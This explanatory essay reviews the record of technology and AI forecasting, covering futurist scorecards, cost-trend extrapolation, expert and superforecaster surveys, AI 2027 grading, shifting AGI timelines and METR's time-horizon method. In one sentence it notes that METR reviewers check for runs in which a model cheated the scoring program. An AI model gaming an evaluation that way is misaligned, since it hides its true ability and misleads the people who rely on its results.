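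Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve to be taken seriously, because these writers' casual guesses did this well and the AI forecasters have also weighed evidence and practiced giving probabilities. He would consider the possibility of transformative AI important enough to act on even if there was a fair chance that these forecasts were no better than Heinlein's.

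The programmer Dan Luu judged a different group much more harshly. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Three had made enough checkable predictions for a meaningful score. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%.

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring. A business partner of his put it at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct. Luu checked the list that the partner had cited and found 4 of 59 correct. Readers of the forum LessWrong separately marked 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, and of their pooled marks, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false".

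Luu objects to pooling because the readers skipped many predictions, so some predictions counted more than others. If the marks for each prediction are averaged instead, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But this is a strict test, since a prediction needs near-unanimous approval to pass. Only 32 predictions (30%) round to "false", and much of the effect of averaging is to move disputed predictions into the middle.

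The treatment of near misses can't explain most of the gap between Karnofsky and Luu. Counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers the novelists' scores by only three to nine percentage points. Two other choices probably matter more:

- **What counts as a prediction.** Arb marked as correct a statement that something "may well" happen, which Luu would have left out because nothing could prove it false.
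- **Whether the date matters.** Most of the novelists' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. Kurzweil gave dates, and Luu enforced them. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate conversations in the early 2000s, which Luu marked wrong because they could not do so usefully in 2010.

Strict grading can also miss successes. Gavin Leech, who worked on Arb's scoring, recalls often smirking at an old claim and then realizing that it had come true under a different name. Even so, some of the gap between the novelists and the futurists seems to be real, because Luu thinks the novelists would still score significantly higher after stricter grading. Luu's method is more useful for planning around a date, while Arb's is more useful for judging whether an imagined technology is likely to prove possible.

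Luu also doubts that modern methods have improved forecasting as much as Karnofsky believes. One model Karnofsky relies on gives a 34% chance of transformative AI if computing gets no cheaper and 88% if it becomes free. Luu argues that the assumption about prices was little more than a guess, so the model makes an intuition look more precise than it is. This is a good reason to distrust the model's exact output, but a weaker objection to Karnofsky's practical conclusion, since even a 34% chance would justify a great deal of preparation. Luu considers that figure too high as well.

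High success rates can also mislead. Luu contrasts the futurists with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. This takes good judgment, but a forecaster who always bets against dramatic change will be wrong in the rare cases when it happens. Luu also praises the programmer Steve Yegge, who knew his field well and got about half of nine predictions right. Luu acknowledges picking such examples from memory, so it is hard to tell how many other well-informed people did badly.

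### Predictions of when AI would arrive

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 published predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single date and measured how many years ahead that date was when the prediction was made. They reported that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts on this measure, and that predictions still open resembled those that had already failed.

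People still cite Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016 Katja Grace traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In the corrected data, the two groups' predictions differ. This doesn't establish that the experts were more accurate, because the only predictions anyone could score were those whose dates had passed without human-level AI, and all of them were wrong.

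Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, a noticeable cluster, but most fell outside that range. The sample may overstate the cluster, since people who expect AI within their readers' lifetimes have more reason to publish a date.

A forecaster can reason well and still give a date that keeps receding. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year will put even odds 20 years away, and will still put them 20 years away next year if nothing has changed their mind. But such a forecast contains no information about whether AI is getting closer. The Metaculus date for AGI, by contrast, has moved earlier since 2020.

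### Extrapolating measured trends

The most systematic tests of technology forecasting use data on costs instead of statements by people. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later costs, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Of the six formulas they tested, two are especially well known:

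- Wright's law: cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)
- Moore's law, in a general form: cost = *c* × e^(−*kt*)

Here *t* is time, and the other letters are constants that differ between technologies. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, while under Moore's law they fall by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012) also found that forecasts based on production beat those based on time, and the result held in randomly chosen subsets of the technologies.

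Wright's law and Moore's law perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(*gt*), then under Wright's law cost falls as e^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *k* equal to *bg*. Their forecasts would diverge if production suddenly sped up or stalled.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 2.5 percentage points for each additional year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

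Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wide the range around such a forecast should be. They used 53 technologies and treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If *σ* is the typical size of a shock and a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after *τ* years is, in the simplest version,

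*σ*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. For a technology with shocks of about 10% a year, the formula gives these typical errors, as the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 20 yearly changes |
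|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

A short record is nearly as good as a long one for forecasting next year's cost, but much worse for forecasting costs in distant years. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, which widens the forecast range. In hindcasts, the errors for many technologies roughly followed the distribution the model predicted. A forecaster can therefore attach probabilities to an extrapolated cost, which was rare in older long-range forecasts.

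This also helps explain why extrapolating a quantified trend tends to predict timing better than judgment does. Measured progress reflects the combined effect of many inventions, investments and setbacks, so a forecaster who extends the trend doesn't have to predict each one. An expert who tries to work out the date from the details can easily overlook a delay or give too much weight to a recent breakthrough. But part of the advantage may be a selection effect, because people can extrapolate only what someone has measured for years, and things that are easy to measure may also be easier to predict.

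The futurists whom Luu graded harshly also relied heavily on trends, but the data often did not support the trends they extended. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual increase was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. If he had plotted the figures since 1950, he would have seen a roughly straight line that was, if anything, flattening.

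Others got a trend right but its consequences wrong. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. A forecaster could not have learned from a cost curve for telephone lines that people would have no use for so many, or that mobile phones and the internet would soon give them other ways to communicate.

### How much carries over to transformative AI

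The evidence for extrapolation applies best to trends such as the price of computing, which people have measured for decades and which will probably keep changing for similar reasons. It applies less well to AI test scores, many of which have only a few years of data. Nobody has a data series for transformative AI itself, so to get from a trend to a date, forecasters have to decide what level would be transformative, the kind of step Dixon got wrong.

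The success rates of old forecasts are even harder to apply to new ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found few lessons he trusted in past long-range forecasts. Many were too vague to judge. The 1964 RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. The forecast came true in 1997 if chess was enough, but it failed if RAND meant general intelligence.

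Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Nor did anyone record what other informed people expected at the time. Asimov's 44% would be impressive if only 5% of equally bold claims by his contemporaries came true, but would show no special skill if 44% did. The studies by Fye and Mullins compare forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser finds those comparisons unconvincing.

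Survivorship bias makes past forecasts look more or less accurate depending on who selects them. People reprint Asimov's prediction about phone screens because it came true, and other old predictions because they are funny. Studying everything a person wrote, as Arb tried to do, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because only famous writers get studied. Forecasts by obscure engineers or government offices may have been much better or much worse.

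The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment avoids most of these faults. Experts gave probabilities, over periods from one to 25 years, for questions with fixed answers, such as whether a ruling party would keep its majority. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Forecasts of mostly three to five years were closer to chance than those of one or two years, but the drop in accuracy was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected from how people describe the study. Most of the questions concerned events that had happened many times before, such as elections and changes in economic growth, so the experts could start from far better base rates than any available for transformative AI.

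## How recent AI forecasts have scored

Since 2016, researchers have run surveys, contests and tournaments to collect forecasts about AI with specific dates or numbers, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. Forecasters usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. They have both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects outside tests.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about particular tasks as well as all tasks together. In the 2016 edition, which had 352 respondents, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and write a bestselling book by 2049. The researchers were too cautious about language, since ChatGPT could write passable school essays by the end of 2022. But they were too optimistic about at least some physical work. They expected robots to fold laundry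 as well as a shop worker by about 2022, and robots could not.

The 2022 survey closed a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to write simple Python programs by around 2027, but chatbots could do this routinely several years earlier. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment website from scratch, and download a language model and train it further without help. Those dates also look late, because one engineer's team of AI agents had built a prototype operating system by 2026.

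Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The dates for 32 individual tasks moved only about one year earlier on average. The 13-year shift shortened the original wait by about a third, and the same proportional change would move a ten-year forecast by more than three years. Changes in the researchers' views on specific tasks therefore can't explain most of the shift in the date for every task.

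### Benchmarks and the existential risk tournament

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict AI benchmark scores. At the time, the best system scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% but the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on recognizing images altered to fool the system.

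In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Of those questions, 38 have now resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

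| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

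Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had in 2024, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The experts were further off on carbon capture. They forecast 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting fast progress made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, which may be partly why the two groups had nearly identical accuracy overall.

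Individual participants did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Even the median of everyone's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not clearly beat the formula. This fits the older evidence for extrapolation, though the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

Correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved near-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is only modest evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions give a rough measure of skill, and noise in the measure pulls correlations toward zero. Still, it leaves no good reason to adopt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because of their general record, or the experts' higher ones because they did better on four AI questions.

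### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Forecasters who follow AI closely predicted benchmark results much more accurately. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

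| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
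| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organizers later updated the reference figures, so some respondents had a much smaller rise left to predict. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous.

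The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions provide little evidence about forecasting skill, but the weapons forecast was low because many respondents thought about whether AI could invent new threats and gave too little attention to how much it could help a novice with known ones.

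Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure used an out-of-date number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for long-range AI forecasts, finished third in the survey but shared the group's biggest error, predicting about $17 billion.

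People who expected machines to do every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think machines are far from doing every task, because they believe the benchmarks leave out most of what jobs require.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

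*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute set up to track forecasts about AI over time. The panel surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025.

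One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each. The panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. An AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The panel was right to think the event more likely than not, but it happened surprisingly early. Spread evenly over the period, the 60% would have implied only about a 5% chance by then.

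This is a single early result, and most of the panel's questions will not resolve for years. Its members also disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports low median forecasts for AI research benchmarks, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a very hard set of programming problems by 2030. The institute plans to check which members are most accurate and what those members believe about other topics.

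Some of the panel's headline figures come from a question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), a forum post, correctly objects that the institute reported the answers as probabilities. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of the others to call it rapid, and that 30% would not be the panelist's probability of rapid progress.

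### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with specific dates and numbers, in which a fictional company automates its own programming and research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo had already made his reputation with a 2021 essay forecasting the years to 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the essay could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the period, though he also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

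In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the early predictions. The last four rows below come from a second round of grading in August 2026, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
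| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| AI handles longer coding tasks | On pace with the underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error |
| AI speeds up AI software research | Well behind |
| Computing power grows | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |
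| Agents impress people but are unreliable and little used by the public | Broadly right |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The lead was two months at most |
| China centralizes its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months behind on one index |
| Leading company can keep out crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Probably not, if AI agents count as attackers |
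| The public becomes more concerned about AI | The largest miss, on the survey chosen to measure it |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario put the step from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, which moves that step to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

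The percentage depends on how the items are combined. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower category average because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which they considered a less direct sign of AI's abilities. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, had put progress only about a month behind the forecast in autumn 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore graded their own forecast more strictly than an outsider did, despite having a reason to be lenient.

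The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% average was too generous because benchmark scores and data center construction raised it, while AI's boost to AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. This is a serious criticism because the rest of the scenario depends on that boost. The AI Futures Project (2026) replied that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was already helping research in early 2025. Much of the shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting estimate, although that estimate was also part of the forecast.

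By August the overall estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's new assessment of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's boost to AI progress was about five months ahead of the scenario. This item had looked the worst in February. The February and November grades rest on different kinds of evidence, and neither measures the boost precisely, so the change is partly a correction of earlier estimates.

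The scenario was also a less firm forecast than readers may assume. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Arrival dates have a long tail of late possibilities, so the most likely year usually comes before the median. If events run a little behind the scenario, they may match what Kokotajlo and colleagues expected.

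*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that openly available models would fade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits, its success rate is 48%, similar to that of the better long-range forecasts from the last century, but because the predictions came without probabilities, it is hard to say whether that is good.

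### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast several measures of AI for the end of the year. One was the time horizon calculated by METR, where Cotra now works. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at just under five hours.

Cotra started from the trend since 2019, in which the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year. At that rate, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

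Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours would then take only one doubling in almost eleven months. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which requires a doubling about every three and a half months.

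Cotra's forecast missed even though Cotra knew the subject and used a sensible method. The forecast depended mostly on the choice of trend. The horizon would have reached about 15 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, and about 35 hours if it doubled every four. Cotra's median assumed a doubling roughly every five months, a compromise that gave considerable weight to older data.

Cotra's range was also narrow for a quantity that is measured so imprecisely. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained few long tasks and the model could do many of them. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With this much measurement error, METR's estimate could have fallen outside a range as narrow as Cotra's even if the forecaster had known exactly how capable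 AI would be in December.

The same noise is a reason not to assume the February correction was right. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's original median, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a system with a 27-hour horizon on harder tasks might have a much longer one on the old test. Cotra had warned that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the true horizon through the end of the year. The original median could therefore have been too low for the models' actual ability, even though it was close to the published measurement.

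Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters thought this slightly high in January. In February, Cotra considered 10% about right again, having found no solid trend that ruled it out.

### How the dates moved

Many forecasters moved their AGI dates later during much of 2025. They had hoped that models trained to reason through mathematics and code would also become good at working on their own. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) says this did not happen automatically, and companies had to train models specifically for such work. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the probability that AI research would be fully automated by 2028, because unusually fast progress had seemed quite possible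 in 2025 and had not happened.

Opinion on AI progress reversed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. In December, after trying newer ones, he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Rob Wiblin had been preparing a video on why AGI timelines were getting longer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), he calls it possibly the worst-timed thing he has published.

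The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts. The table gives median dates for an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April and earlier figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
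| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Most of the April change came from two inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland decided time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. He said he did this because Opus 4.6 was impressive, so one model affected both the estimated rate of progress and the estimated amount of progress still needed.

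In August they added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and 5, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, an adjusted estimate from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to November 2027.

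The November revision was much larger and concerned the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now put their medians between May and November 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, two of the three forecasters had expected even the automated coder to arrive later than that.

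The main cause was METR's assessment, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model-based forecast, less than three months old, had given a speedup that large by November a probability of under 4%. They then estimated new dates in several ways, mostly by extending recent trends, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. A model that has just failed this badly can still be useful once adjusted, but its new dates deserve wider ranges than before.

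### Are moving forecasts a signal?

When many careful people move their dates earlier, treating the shift as additional evidence usually double-counts the evidence that changed their minds. For example, a forecaster who has already considered METR's report learns little more if Lifland moves his dates earlier because of it.

The forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In April he gave some weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than he did. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely and moved nearer to Lifland's. Even Redwood Research's skeptical essay *What's up with Anthropic predicting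 AGI by early 2027* acknowledges comments or discussion from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

None of this is improper, and discussion often improves forecasts. But it means that agreement adds less than it seems to. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

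Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but shared data, friends and assumptions could easily make it high.

Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. In August, all three of the AI Futures Project's methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The group had tried to choose the inputs without looking at the results, but acknowledged that its existing views might have unconsciously biased its choices.

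Opinion can also swing while the technology advances steadily. Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had risen at a roughly constant rate since September 2024. Forecast dates moved later and then earlier during that period. At least one of those swings was probably an overreaction, unless people had learned something the index doesn't measure, such as whether agents were reliable enough to use. They may have, because a steady rise in ability can make an agent suddenly worth using.

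A revision is more informative when it comes from people outside this circle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in April and May both groups on its panel expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. Economists and generalist forecasters have fewer ties to AI companies, although they follow much of the same news.

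A long run of revisions in one direction suggests a bias, since forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier next year should do so now. The Metaculus forecast for AGI has moved so much earlier since 2020 that its first versions probably gave too little probability to fast progress. The current version may not have the same bias, because forecasters who notice such a pattern can overcorrect.

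### The current spread of dates

| Forecaster | When | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task / every occupation | 2047 / 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI | About 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

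The dates differ partly because they are for different events, and AI could outperform every AI researcher years before machines take over most physical work. The researchers' forecasts are also three years old.

But forecasters also disagree. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves itself. Earlier that month, Lifland and colleagues had given a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Patel, who had recently shortened his forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

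Medians make these views look further apart than they are. A 20% chance within about two years is very high for someone with a median of 2040. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Erdil's date for full automation falls within that range, thirty years before its end.

According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil is how informative they think benchmarks are about progress toward full automation, so better benchmark forecasts will not settle their disagreement. The AI Futures Project's latest medians can be tested directly within a year by checking whether companies have AI researchers that can replace their human ones. Erdil's median will take much longer to test, though an intelligence explosion before 2029 would count heavily against it.

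## Capability trends as signals

Lifland and Erdil's disagreement over benchmarks is partly about what a rising score measures. Forecasters rely most on two trends, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen quickly, but neither directly measures progress toward full automation.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

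A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Typically about four people try each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

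An AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* determines how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(*t*) equals *α*/*β*.

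Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and *β* is 0.6. The curve predicts a 65% chance of success on a task half that long and a 35% chance on one twice that long. The model's chance is at least 80% only on tasks of about five and a half hours or less.

The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI spends on it, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

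A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for far more than the 50% figure suggests.

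### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 result, a time horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months requires a doubling every 4.2 months, which is reasonably close to the paper's estimate given that the tasks changed.

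METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are also more often guesses.

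Collecting human baselines for long tasks takes a lot of work. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and some of those attempts will fail. Human performance is also becoming a less useful comparison, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

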